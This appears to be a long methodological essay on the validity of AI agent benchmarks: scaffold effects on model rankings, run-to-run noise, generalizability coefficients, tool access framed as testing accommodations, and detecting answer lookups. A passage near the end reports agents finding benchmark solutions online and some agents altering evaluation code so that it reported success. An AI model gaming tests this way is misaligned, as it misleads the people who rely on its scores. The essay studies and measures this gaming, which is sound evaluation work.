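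Judged by Kane's requirement that the argument be complete, the main fault here is that nothing in the developer's list connects the tasks to a junior administrator's job, and nobody has tested junior administrators on them. But a developer could meet that requirement with weak evidence for every step, because Kane's approach sets no standard for how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues call this one of the trickiest parts of checking validity and say only that the standard should be higher when the stakes are higher. Kane himself wrote in 2006 that validity theory had been more successful at producing general frameworks than clear guidance for particular cases, in a passage quoted by NAGB, the board that oversees a national school assessment in the United States.

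A causal definition of validity wouldn't stop the developer either, since the developer could just as easily assert that administrative skill exists and causes the scores. Committing to a claim before seeing the result is better protection. For example, the developer could announce that it will call the agent fit for support work only if the agent resolves at least 70 of 100 unseen requests without causing an outage. Outsiders could then object in advance that 70 is too low or the requests are too easy, and the developer couldn't quietly change the claim after a bad result. People who work backwards from an existing score can't make this commitment for that data, but they can make it for the next set of tasks.

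In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to including decisions in the validity argument. He considers the meaning of a score and the justification for using it to be incompatible concerns, and thinks that calling both "validity" has held back theory and practice. A company might be wrong to deploy an agent because a cheaper product does as well or because a contract forbids automated access to customers' servers, but the score could still be an accurate estimate that the agent completes 60 percent of the company's support requests.

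Kane's chain can accommodate much of this because the decision is a separate inference at the end, which an evaluator can reject while keeping the earlier ones. Confusion arises when someone gives a single verdict on the whole chain. A report that the score is "not valid for deployment" could mean that the 60 percent is wrong, or that it is right but the company needs 90 percent. The developer would repair the test in the first case and improve the agent in the second, so the evaluator should say which inference failed.

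## Does the scaffold change which model scores higher?

If an evaluator claims only that one model does certain tasks better than another, the scores can vary between scaffolds as long as the same model leads. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 scores 60 percent in one scaffold and a rival scores 55. If a second scaffold adds six points to both, Sonnet still leads by five. If it adds six points to Sonnet and twelve to the rival, the rival leads by one, so which model scores higher depends on the evaluator's choice of scaffold.

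To separate the two cases, write the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ as

$$X_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all pairs, $\alpha_m$ is the amount by which the model's own average differs from it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the scaffold. The model–scaffold interaction, $\gamma_{mh}$, is what the particular pairing adds or takes away beyond those averages, and $\varepsilon_{mh}$ is the luck of the run. The difference between models A and B in the same scaffold is then

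$$X_{Ah} - X_{Bh} = (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ah} - \gamma_{Bh}) + (\varepsilon_{Ah} - \varepsilon_{Bh}).$$

The scaffold's average effect, $\beta_h$, drops out of the comparison between models. Scaffolds could shift every model's score by the same 20 points without changing the differences between them. The dispute is about how large $\gamma$ is relative to those differences.

### ARC-AGI-3: a large effect, but the same winner

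Few scaffold effects are as large as those on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games in ARC Prize's plain interface and 38.3 percent when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on its Semi-Private games, which it does not publish, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
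|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI also gives 7.8 percent as Sol's score on the benchmark, without naming the set of games. Astra, the newer model, scored 99.9 percent, which is 92 points higher. That gap includes the effect of the interface, because Astra had memory features that its developer designed for it and Sol did not. Astra's figure is also the best of twelve results. If Sol's score came from the Semi-Private games, the fair comparison is with Astra's best score in the plain interface, 62.7 percent. The gap is then 55 points, and the other 37 points came from Astra's change of interface.

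Astra scores higher than Sol with or without the extra features. Its score in the plain interface was even higher than Sol's with the features, although those scores come from different games. It is harder to tell whether there is an interaction, meaning that the features helped one model more than the other. At maximum effort, Astra gained 36 points out of a possible 37, and Sol gained 25, but Sol's score nearly tripled while Astra's rose by little more than half. Which model benefited more therefore depends on whether the gain is measured in points or as a ratio. A reversal in ranking would not have this ambiguity, because rescaling the scores cannot change which model scores higher in each scaffold.

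The interface also changes how much reasoning effort matters. In the plain interface, raising Astra's effort from low to max added 45 points. With the provider's features, it added only 0.6 points because every setting was already close to the ceiling. In the plain interface, a rival that scored 50 percent would beat Astra at medium effort and lose to it at high, so evaluators comparing models there have to match their reasoning effort.

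Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort in the plain interface. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes its thinking into its visible reply, which the plain interface keeps. With the provider's features, Astra scored 1.3 points higher with low effort than with no reasoning, which may be due to chance.

### Claude and GPT in four scaffolds

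ARC-AGI-3 offers only a few models in two interfaces. Researchers can look for interactions directly with a factorial design, in which they run every model in every scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models and four scaffolds on three benchmarks. The scaffolds were OpenHands, an open platform for software agents; DeepSeek Harness (DSH), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek; PI, a lean scaffold with four tools; and openJiuwen, a framework from which the researchers assembled a coding agent. They also ran OpenAI's Codex with GPT and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude, for a total of 66 configurations. They requested high reasoning effort throughout and mostly kept each scaffold's default settings.

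On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the numbers of tasks solved were:

| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 34.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 25.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 24.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 10.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks (7.94 points) in OpenHands and trails it by 19 tasks (30.16 points) in PI. An evaluator using OpenHands would name a different best model from one using any of the other three scaffolds. DeepSeek V4 Pro is clearly behind the best model in all four.

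A model does not always score highest in its own developer's scaffold. Claude scored highest in Claude Code on two of the benchmarks, but it did better in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench. GPT did not score highest in Codex on any of the benchmarks.

Li and colleagues read logs to find out why the models responded so differently. One cause was how a scaffold handles a command that never finishes. In one task, Kimi had to move the text in an image. In both PI and openJiuwen, it started an image editor in a way that left the program waiting indefinitely for input. openJiuwen's shell timed out after 300 seconds and returned an error. Kimi then diagnosed the problem, found that the editor had already written the image, and finished in 11 minutes. PI's shell has no default time limit and Kimi had not set one, so the call never returned and Kimi failed at the 40-minute deadline. GPT-6 Astra set its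 own limit on more than half of its shell calls in PI, so the missing default affected it less.

OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. This rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit command without the text to insert. Kimi did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate commands for writing and editing.

These are plausible reasons for a real interaction between model and scaffold, since each depends on a tendency of one model and a rule of one scaffold. But not every failure was of this kind. In 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench, an error in the provider's data stream cut off a turn. Li and colleagues attribute such losses to the scaffold's weak recovery, but Kimi might have scored better in PI on a day with fewer connection errors.

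### How much could be luck?

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much scores vary between runs. To interpret a five-task lead, it helps to know how much the score for the same model and scaffold would change on a rerun.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collecting 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They ran three models in two scaffolds, with ten runs of each pair at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. A score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, which should remove most of the randomness, the standard deviation between runs exceeded 1.5 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs and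 a one-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this range does not apply everywhere, so evaluators need to measure the spread on their own tasks. The spread also varies by model. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep modifying the same web application, three repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.4 points for Claude Fable 5 but about 2.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. The 0.1-point gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on the benchmark's leaderboard is therefore too small to show which is better.

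Scores on Terminal-Bench, which has 63 tasks, are noisier than scores on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. If a model's attempts are independent and it has a 50% chance of passing each task, the standard-error formula used earlier gives a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. The formula gives the most noise possible for a given average score, because tasks that the model always passes or always fails add none. If results on Terminal-Bench tasks varied only as much between runs as those on SWE-bench Verified tasks, the standard deviation would still be about 4 points. The difference between two Terminal-Bench scores therefore has a standard deviation of 6 to 9 points.

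Claude's 7.9-point lead in OpenHands is roughly one standard deviation, so another run could easily put GPT ahead. GPT's 30-point lead in PI is more than three standard deviations. The 38-point shift between the two scaffolds is also at least three times its standard deviation, although this is the largest shift among the six pairs of scaffolds. The data are good evidence that the scaffold changes the gap between the two models, but weak evidence that Claude is really ahead in any of the four scaffolds.

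The other two benchmarks support the first conclusion. On all three, Claude does best relative to GPT in OpenHands, next best in openJiuwen, then in DSH, and worst in PI. If the order were random on each benchmark, the chance that the second and third would both match the first would be 1 in 576. But the gaps are smaller. On ALE-CLI, a set of 99 professional tasks, GPT leads in all four scaffolds, by 0.7 to 8.2 points. The same interaction between model and scaffold changes which model scores higher on one benchmark but not on another, depending on how far apart the models are to begin with.

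### Bigger grids and repeated runs

*Harness-Bench* ran ten models in seven scaffolds, once each, on 274 general office and software tasks. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

Some of this variation is chance. If the noise were like that on SWE-bench Verified, adjusted for the smaller number of tasks, the best of seven *identical* scaffolds would beat the worst by about 5.5 points on average. Partial credit probably makes these scores less noisy than that, but gaps of 5 points are still weak evidence of a real difference. The Nanobot scaffold was the worst for six of the ten models. That looks like an average effect of the scaffold, which does not distort comparisons between models.

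GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds and a close second in Nanobot. Five different models came second in those six. The top model in this grid is therefore stable across scaffolds, but there is almost no indication of which model is second-best, because seven of the ten have averages within two points of one another.

*Harness-Bench* tests whether the best pairings of model and scaffold carry over to new tasks. It picks the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compares those choices with a single shared scaffold on held-out tasks. The tailored choices changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. If large interactions in mean scores held across tasks, matching scaffolds to models should have raised the mean. Matching did raise the share of tasks on which the system satisfied every requirement, by about 2.6 points. The interaction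 therefore depends on how the tasks are scored. For example, the choice of scaffold may make little difference to how much of a report a model gets right, but more to whether it finishes the last section.

Wang and colleagues repeated every run of their medical tasks three times, which makes it possible to separate interaction from luck. They tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks and divided the variation in scores into four parts:

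| Kind of task | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Retrieval from long histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Browser work | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The interaction column includes some chance variation because an average of three runs only approximates a model's true score. With 25 pairs and three runs of each, chance alone should put about 16/50 as much variation into the interaction column as into the run-to-run column. For clinical data workflows, chance would account for 12.7 of the 14.1 percent, so nearly all of the interaction could be noise. For retrieval, it would account for only 4.1 of the 14.4 percent, so the interaction is probably real. On average, chance would account for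 about half of the 11.9 percent.

Wang and colleagues are also cautious about naming a best scaffold. The 95 percent interval for the leading scaffold's advantage over the next one excluded zero in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type, both involving GPT-OSS-120B in Claude Code.

### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

If scaffolds mainly make up for models' weaknesses, the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve. For example, a model that sets its own time limits doesn't need a shell that sets them. *Harness-Bench* offers some support for this. It measured each model's sensitivity as the standard deviation of its seven mean scores and found a rank correlation of −0.76 between sensitivity and the model's average score, so higher-scoring models tended to vary less. Without Qwen, the correlation is −0.67.

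Part of that correlation comes from how the two numbers are calculated. A model that fails badly in one or two scaffolds gets both a wider spread and a lower average. Qwen's average is 52.8, but without Goose and Nanobot it would be 61.9. Ranking the ten models by their best score instead weakens the correlation to about −0.5. This biases the correlation in the other direction, because a wide spread tends to raise a model's best score, so the true value is probably somewhere in between. The pattern does not hold for fully completed tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and one of the smaller spreads, but the share of tasks it finished completely varied by 9 points between scaffolds.

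Starace predicted before his experiment on GAIA that stronger models would be less sensitive, and the results went against him. He ran each question three times in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. In the second, the model takes three roles in turn, planning, acting and rating the result. In the third, it writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. On the harder questions, after he excluded runs affected by a software fault, the percentages of correct answers were:

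| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

GPT-5.5 scores highest in ReAct, Opus in the second scaffold and Gemini in the third. Opus's and Gemini's leads are within the margin of error, and GPT-5.5 scores highest in the second scaffold if the faulty runs count as failures. Still, Starace rejected the hypothesis that the scaffold affects all five models equally (p < 0.0001), whichever way he treated those runs. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, has the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points.

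That gap depends on ReAct, whose tools differed from those of the other two scaffolds, so Starace calls the comparison between those two the clean one. There the gaps are 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which again matches the ordering he predicted within the Claude family. The ordering doesn't fully hold for other companies' models, since Gemini still differs by 11 points and GPT-5.5 by 4. But much of the apparent disagreement with *Harness-Bench* may come from ReAct's tools rather than from how the scaffolds organize the work.

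Some evidence suggests that the answer also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with the more elaborate OpenCode, using ten models from two families. OpenCode helped weaker models most on bug repair, but on open-ended work, such as generating a whole code repository, only the more capable models could reliably use its extra features. Bug repair follows much the same steps every time, so a scaffold can supply steps that a model would otherwise miss. In a large project, the model has to decide when to call on a specialised helper and how to use its report, which a weak model may do badly.

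A ceiling on scores can also produce the first pattern. On GAIA's easier questions, the best scores for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 are all about 84 percent. If most of the remaining questions are faulty or too hard for every model, no scaffold can move the three models' scores far apart, however much the models depend on it.

### Why the same table can support both sides

Other studies find small effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Naman Vats and Oleg Golev, reports differences of at most 8 points for each of two recent models. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), a study of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the ranking of the systems stable. He also cites a large study of safety benchmarks in which scaffold effects were small once the researchers kept the question format constant.

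These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' reversals, because the two sides often compare the scaffold's effect with score gaps of different sizes. An 8-point shift is too small to put DeepSeek V4 Pro ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, but it could easily reverse the order of two models 3 points apart if it helped only the lower-scoring one.

The Terminal-Bench table makes this concrete. Count scores as tasks solved, and let $M$ be the number of models and $H$ the number of scaffolds. The total variation is the sum of squared differences between the scores and their overall average, and it splits into three parts:

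$$SS_M = H\sum_m (\bar X_m - \bar X)^2, \qquad SS_H = M\sum_h (\bar X_h - \bar X)^2,$$

$$SS_{MH} = \sum_{m,h} (X_{mh} - \bar X_m - \bar X_h + \bar X)^2 .$$

How much the scaffold appears to matter depends on which models are compared. With all five models and the four shared scaffolds, $SS_M$ is 2,340.8, $SS_H$ is 45.8 and $SS_{MH}$ is 265.2. The model accounts for 88 percent of the total, the scaffold for 2 percent, and interaction mixed with noise for the remaining 10 percent, so scaffolds seem to hardly matter. With only Claude and GPT, whose scores are unchanged, the shares become 42 percent for the model, 13 percent for the scaffold and 46 percent for interaction and noise.

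Generalizability theory turns such shares into an estimate of how far a result would carry over to other conditions. Cronbach and others developed it for tests of people, where the conditions might be different examiners or sets of questions. Here they are scaffolds. The theory treats the four scaffolds as a sample from a larger collection and estimates the variance between models, $\sigma^2_M$, separately from the variance due to interaction and noise, $\sigma^2_{MH}$:

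$$\sigma^2_{MH} = \frac{SS_{MH}}{(M-1)(H-1)}, \qquad \sigma^2_M = \frac{1}{H}\left(\frac{SS_M}{M-1} - \sigma^2_{MH}\right).$$

The subtraction is necessary because a model's average over four scaffolds still contains some interaction and luck, which would otherwise pass for a difference between models. The generalizability coefficient for a test in $n$ scaffolds is then

$$G_n = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MH}/n}.$$

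For a single scaffold, $G_1$ is roughly the correlation one should expect between the models' scores in two scaffolds drawn at random. With five models, $\sigma^2_{MH}$ is $265.2/12 = 22.1$ and $\sigma^2_M$ is $(585.2 - 22.1)/4 = 140.8$, so

$$G_1 = \frac{140.8}{140.8 + 22.1} \approx 0.86 .$$

With only Claude and GPT, the two variances are 49.8 and 21.6, and

$$G_1 = \frac{21.6}{21.6 + 49.8} \approx 0.30 .$$

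A test in one scaffold therefore orders the five models well but orders the top two much less reliably. Most of the drop in the coefficient comes from the narrower range of models, which cuts $\sigma^2_M$ to less than a sixth of its five-model value. With the interaction unchanged, this would have lowered the coefficient to 0.49. The rest of the drop comes from the unusually strong interaction between these two models and the scaffolds.

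Two models can only illustrate the point. Their $\sigma^2_M$ rests on a single difference, so the estimate of 0.30 is extremely uncertain, and Claude and GPT are an obvious pair to pick after seeing the reversal. A better check uses Li and colleagues' results for the same five models and four scaffolds on TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general terminal tasks. The models' averages range only from 57 to 64 percent, compared with 7 to 54 percent on Terminal-Bench. The shares are 33 percent for the model, 30 for the scaffold and 37 for interaction and noise, and $G_1$ is 0.29. Comparing the five models on TUA-Bench, where their averages are similar, is therefore about as sensitive to the choice of scaffold as comparing the two leading models on the harder Terminal-Bench.

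Wang and colleagues' medical results follow the same pattern. They divide the variation in scores when only the scaffold changes by the variation when only the model changes. On retrieval from long histories, this ratio is 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with the three in their main comparison. They contrast this with the ratio of 7.8 that Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported for three frontier models on part of SWE-bench. Frontier models tend to score close together, which makes the ratio larger.

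Because each pair was run only once, the Terminal-Bench table doesn't show how much of $\sigma^2_{MH}$ is luck. The largest possible noise, by the formula, averages about 11.5 across the twenty pairs, so up to half of the 22.1 in the five-model calculation might disappear if Li and colleagues averaged many runs. For Claude and GPT, the corresponding share is about 30 percent. Averaging would not remove the interaction itself, because PI would still give Kimi a shell with no time limit in every run.

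Testing in more scaffolds reduces both. With four scaffolds, the coefficient rises from 0.86 to 0.96 for the five models, and from 0.30 to 0.63 for Claude and GPT. On the same estimates, an evaluator would need about ten scaffolds to reach 0.8 for Claude and GPT. A buyer who has already chosen one of those scaffolds would do better to spend the same money on repeated runs in that one.

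## When is a tool part of the ability being tested?

The largest gap Starace found between scaffolds, 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, may have come partly from a difference in web tools. Evaluators can average over scaffolds to reduce such differences, but they still have to decide whether the model should have those tools at all. A search engine can supply some of the knowledge that a test of what the model knows should measure, but a test of research ability without one leaves out much of the job. School examiners have faced the same problem for decades, often over calculators.

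### Calculators in two mathematics tests

The US armed forces use an aptitude test called the ASVAB to decide who can enlist and which jobs suit them. In one sample question, applicants must find the square root of 27/3. An applicant working by hand has to divide 27 by 3 and then find the square root of 9. If she stops after the division, she may choose 9, which is one of the possible answers. With a calculator, she could get the right answer without understanding the steps. In *The Use of Calculators on the ASVAB* (2018), the defence department's Office of People Analytics defends the ban on calculators because the question tests those steps, and because some military jobs still require calculation by hand in the field.

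By contrast, the SAT, which American colleges use for admissions, allows calculators throughout its mathematics section, according to the College Board's *Digital SAT Suite Overview*. The *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite*, also from the College Board, describes a graphing calculator built into the testing software for everyone. College students normally have calculators, so it makes sense to predict their college work from a test that allows them. Suppose a question asks after how many months a cheap phone with an expensive contract costs more in total than an expensive phone with a cheap contract. The student has to turn the description into an equation herself, and the calculator only keeps a mistake in long division from making her answer wrong.

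A calculator can also introduce new score differences that are irrelevant to the ability being tested. The Office of People Analytics cites studies in which some questions became harder with a calculator, frequent users were less likely to finish in time, and stronger examinees benefited more than weaker ones. Skill with the calculator then affects the score. The office adds that if it allowed calculators, it would have to rescale the scores, which would cancel any overall gain. But applicants who gained more than average would still move up the ranking relative to those who gained less.

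### Who should benefit from help

In testing, an accommodation is a change in conditions for someone who faces a barrier. Common examples are Braille, extra time and a person who reads the questions aloud. Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates target skills, which the test should measure, from access skills, which a person needs to take part. In a history exam, seeing the print is an access skill, so the school can give a pupil with poor sight a reader without changing what the score means.

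When someone reads a reading test aloud to a test-taker, that person does part of the work being tested. A research summary from the National Assessment Governing Board (NAGB) concludes that reading aloud probably changes what a reading test measures, and advises against combining scores from read-aloud tests with scores from ordinary ones. Extra time may be acceptable if the test isn't meant to measure reading speed.

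Researchers have looked for a way to check such decisions with data. Let $A_n$ and $S_n$ be the average scores, with the accommodation and under standard conditions, of pupils who need it. Let $A_o$ and $S_o$ be the same averages for other pupils. The difference between the two groups' gains is

$$D = (A_n - S_n) - (A_o - S_o).$$

The interaction hypothesis is that a justified accommodation raises the scores of test-takers who face a barrier unrelated to the ability being tested, and does not change the scores of those who don't. The reasoning is that removing such a barrier cannot help someone who never faced it.

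*The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, by Sireci, Li and Scarpati, reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, researchers gave a science test to 422 eighth-grade pupils, some of whom received a dictionary containing only words from the test. Pupils who were still learning English scored higher with the dictionary (an effect size of about 0.38), while the other pupils' scores did not change significantly. But in an experiment with 1,174 pupils, simplifying the language of mathematics problems had no significant effect on the gap between English learners and other pupils.

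The most common result was that all pupils gained, but those who needed help gained more. Extra time is the clearest example. Other studies found no difference between the groups' gains. Fletcher, Francis and colleagues (2009) tested seventh-grade pupils with a package that included reading aloud. Poor and average readers both benefited, and the difference between their gains was not statistically significant.

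Sireci and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, which requires only that $D$ be positive. If a test isn't meant to measure speed and all pupils score higher with more time, the standard limit was probably too short for everyone, and the examiner can extend it for the whole class. Lovett also allows this, but first wants the examiner to check again whether the accommodation affects a target skill.

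That check is essential because neither version of the hypothesis can show which skills are irrelevant. A spelling checker in a spelling test would help poor spellers enormously and perfect spellers not at all, so it would satisfy even the strict hypothesis while making the test useless. Real accommodations can have a similar problem. Buzick and Stone (2014), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation*, found that reading aloud raised the scores of pupils with disabilities by an average of 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests, where it replaces part of the skill being measured, but only 0.13 on mathematics tests.

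The evidence for many accommodations is also limited. In a recent review by NCEO, an American research centre on educational outcomes, eight of 13 studies had fewer than 50 participants.

### A test for AI tools

An AI evaluator can make these checks in the same order. She first states the claim, lists the skills that the tasks require and marks each one as a target or access skill. Then she asks whether the tool performs any of the target skills, and whether it will be available where the claim applies. Lovett warns that performance with an accommodation may not carry over to situations without it. Similarly, a model that scores well with web search may not do as well on a closed company network.

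Comparing scores with and without the tool helps only after these steps. Schools can compare pupils who have a diagnosed disability to pupils who don't, but evaluators have no comparable diagnosis for models. A model may also gain little from a tool because its developer never trained it to use one. It is therefore easier to vary the barrier in the test than to vary which models take it.

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model can turn business problems into equations, and suspects that it loses points through slips in arithmetic. She writes every problem twice, once with easy numbers and once with awkward ones, and runs the model on both versions with and without a code interpreter. The second row of results shows what she would see if code only helped with the arithmetic, and the third what she might see if it did more:

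| Condition | Easy numbers | Awkward numbers |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 70% | 50% |
| Code fixes only the arithmetic | 70% | 70% |
| Code also does other work | 85% | 85% |

If code fixes only the arithmetic, the model does as well on problems with awkward numbers as it did without code on problems with easy ones. In the last row, it also gains 15 points on problems where arithmetic was hardly an obstacle. Perhaps it wrote a program that tried thousands of possible answers until one satisfied the problem's conditions. That method might be useful in practice, but the score would no longer measure skill in setting up equations.

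The difference $D$ is 20 points in both cases, since $20 - 0 = 35 - 15$, so testing the weaker hypothesis doesn't distinguish them. The evaluator has to look at the gain on easy numbers separately, then read some logs to find out what caused it.

Unlike a calculator, which has a fixed set of functions, a code interpreter lets a model build new tools during the test. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code on the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model wrote parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. It then checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

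Astra wrote those programs, so the ability to write them belongs to the model. But the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter, and ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The same result would be direct evidence of whether Astra can investigate an unfamiliar system by writing software.

Schools also provide accommodations partly because pupils have a right to fair treatment. A developer has no similar right to have its model's weaknesses offset, so an evaluator can decide whether to allow a tool based only on what makes the claim about the model's ability accurate. Web access also sometimes lets a model find the answers to the test, which a pupil's dictionary normally doesn't contain.

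### What scores with and without tools support

Code execution is easiest to classify when an evaluation claims to measure ability at a particular job. A software engineer needs a shell to run tests, so taking it away would add difficulty unrelated to the ability being tested. In a test of mental arithmetic, code would do all the work the test is supposed to measure. Mathematical reasoning is harder to classify, because a program can check a conjecture on a million cases and let the model answer without proving anything. An evaluator who wants to measure the ability to write proofs can allow code but score the proof itself.

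An evaluation can also leave out tools that the claim assumes the system has. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and in which adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10 percent. A low score without a tool may therefore be weak evidence about a system that normally has it.

Web search changes what a test of expert knowledge measures. Suppose a model answers 45 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, and 60 percent with web search and a code interpreter. The 45 percent score is evidence of how well the model answers such questions from its training and its own reasoning, but it doesn't separate the two, since the model may remember some answers it couldn't work out. The 60 percent score is for the model with those tools, and it supports a claim about expert work only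 if the answers were not online.

The model might have gained 20 questions in every hundred and lost five, for example because a wrong web page misled it, so the 15-point difference doesn't measure the share of questions that required outside knowledge. The difference also doesn't show which tool helped, since the evaluator added both at once. To find out, she would need to run four conditions: neither tool, search alone, code alone and both. If a rival scored 52 percent without tools, she couldn't conclude from the first model's 60 percent with tools that it is better, because it scored 45 percent without them.

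Memory makes an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's best score on the hidden games rises from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. ARC Prize lists four abilities that the benchmark tests: exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Retaining earlier reasoning is not on the list, which suggests that it is an access skill. But ARC Prize defends its plain interface by arguing that a model should choose which notes to keep, and this comes close to treating memory as a target skill.

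The memory features also made Astra more efficient on games it could solve without them. Across 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that it solved both with and without the features, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with them.

### When a tool finds the answer

Some tools let a model pass without using the ability being tested. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases, mostly from 2025, in which agents in cybersecurity tests found the solutions on blogs and web agents found the benchmark's own dataset. Coding agents looked up a later version of the project they were supposed to repair. An agent asked to reproduce a scientific figure could read the result in an accompanying text file and skip the analysis. Some agents altered the evaluation code so it reported success. If the scorer checks only the final result, all of these can count as ordinary passes.

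Such cases show that the problem occurs in several kinds of test, but not how often it occurs. In 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed two tasks for version 4.0 because their solutions were public. We can't tell from this whether any agent looked up the solutions.

Evaluators have to read the logs to measure how often lookup inflates a score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators first define what they are looking for and make sure the logs contain the agent's full instructions. Otherwise nobody can tell a forbidden shortcut from permitted research. The evaluators then write criteria, refine them on example logs and usually have a language model apply them to the rest. People check a sample not used in the refinement. Finally, the evaluators count the cases in passed and failed attempts separately, because lookups that occur almost entirely in failed attempts can't have raised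 the score much.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts and passes 60. The judging model flags 12 of the passes as lookups. Human checks show that 75 percent of its flags are correct and that it catches 90 percent of the real cases. The estimated number of passes that relied on lookup is then

$$\frac{12 \times 0.75}{0.90} = 10.$$

The evaluator still has to decide what to do with those ten attempts. The agent's score is 50 percent if she counts them as failures, 56 percent (50 out of 90) if she drops them, and 60 percent if she leaves them as successes.

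Some people would still count the lookups as successes, because a user who wants a bug repaired may be just as happy with a published repair as with a new one. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed under different conditions. A published repair won't help with a bug in a company's private code. But a lookup isn't evidence that the agent would have failed without it, so the success rate without lookup on these 100 attempts would lie somewhere between 50 and 60 percent.

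Logs can show that an agent opened a page containing the answer, but they usually can't show that the model memorized the answer during training. Turning off web search stops the agent from finding the answer online, but the model may still have memorized it.

The definition of success can matter even more when evaluators convert passes into a time horizon. METR reported horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on what it counted as success. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider the figures robust.

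A modest change in success rates can have such a large effect because a time horizon is the task length at which a slowly falling curve crosses 50 percent. Suppose a model's success rate drops by 5 points every time the tasks double in length. A rule that adds 5 points at every length then doubles the horizon. A rule that adds 23 points multiplies it by

$$2^{23/5} \approx 24.$$

A test of whether Sol can do a week of honest engineering needs a rule that excludes shortcuts. There is more reason to include them when the concern is what Sol might achieve by any available means, as long as the same shortcuts would exist outside the test.

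### Computing resources as a tool

Evaluators also provide tools they don't think to list. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) gives the example of a language server, a program that points out mistakes in code while the agent is writing it. Programmers' machines usually have one, but a bare test machine may not. Without it, the agent discovers the same mistakes later, after it has built more code on top of them.

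The operating system can also affect which tools an agent chooses. Microsoft ran the same prompts on Windows and Linux with four models, and several chose different programming tools for the same task. Microsoft doesn't report how much either factor changed scores, so these findings are a reason to record the environment but can't be used to estimate its effect.

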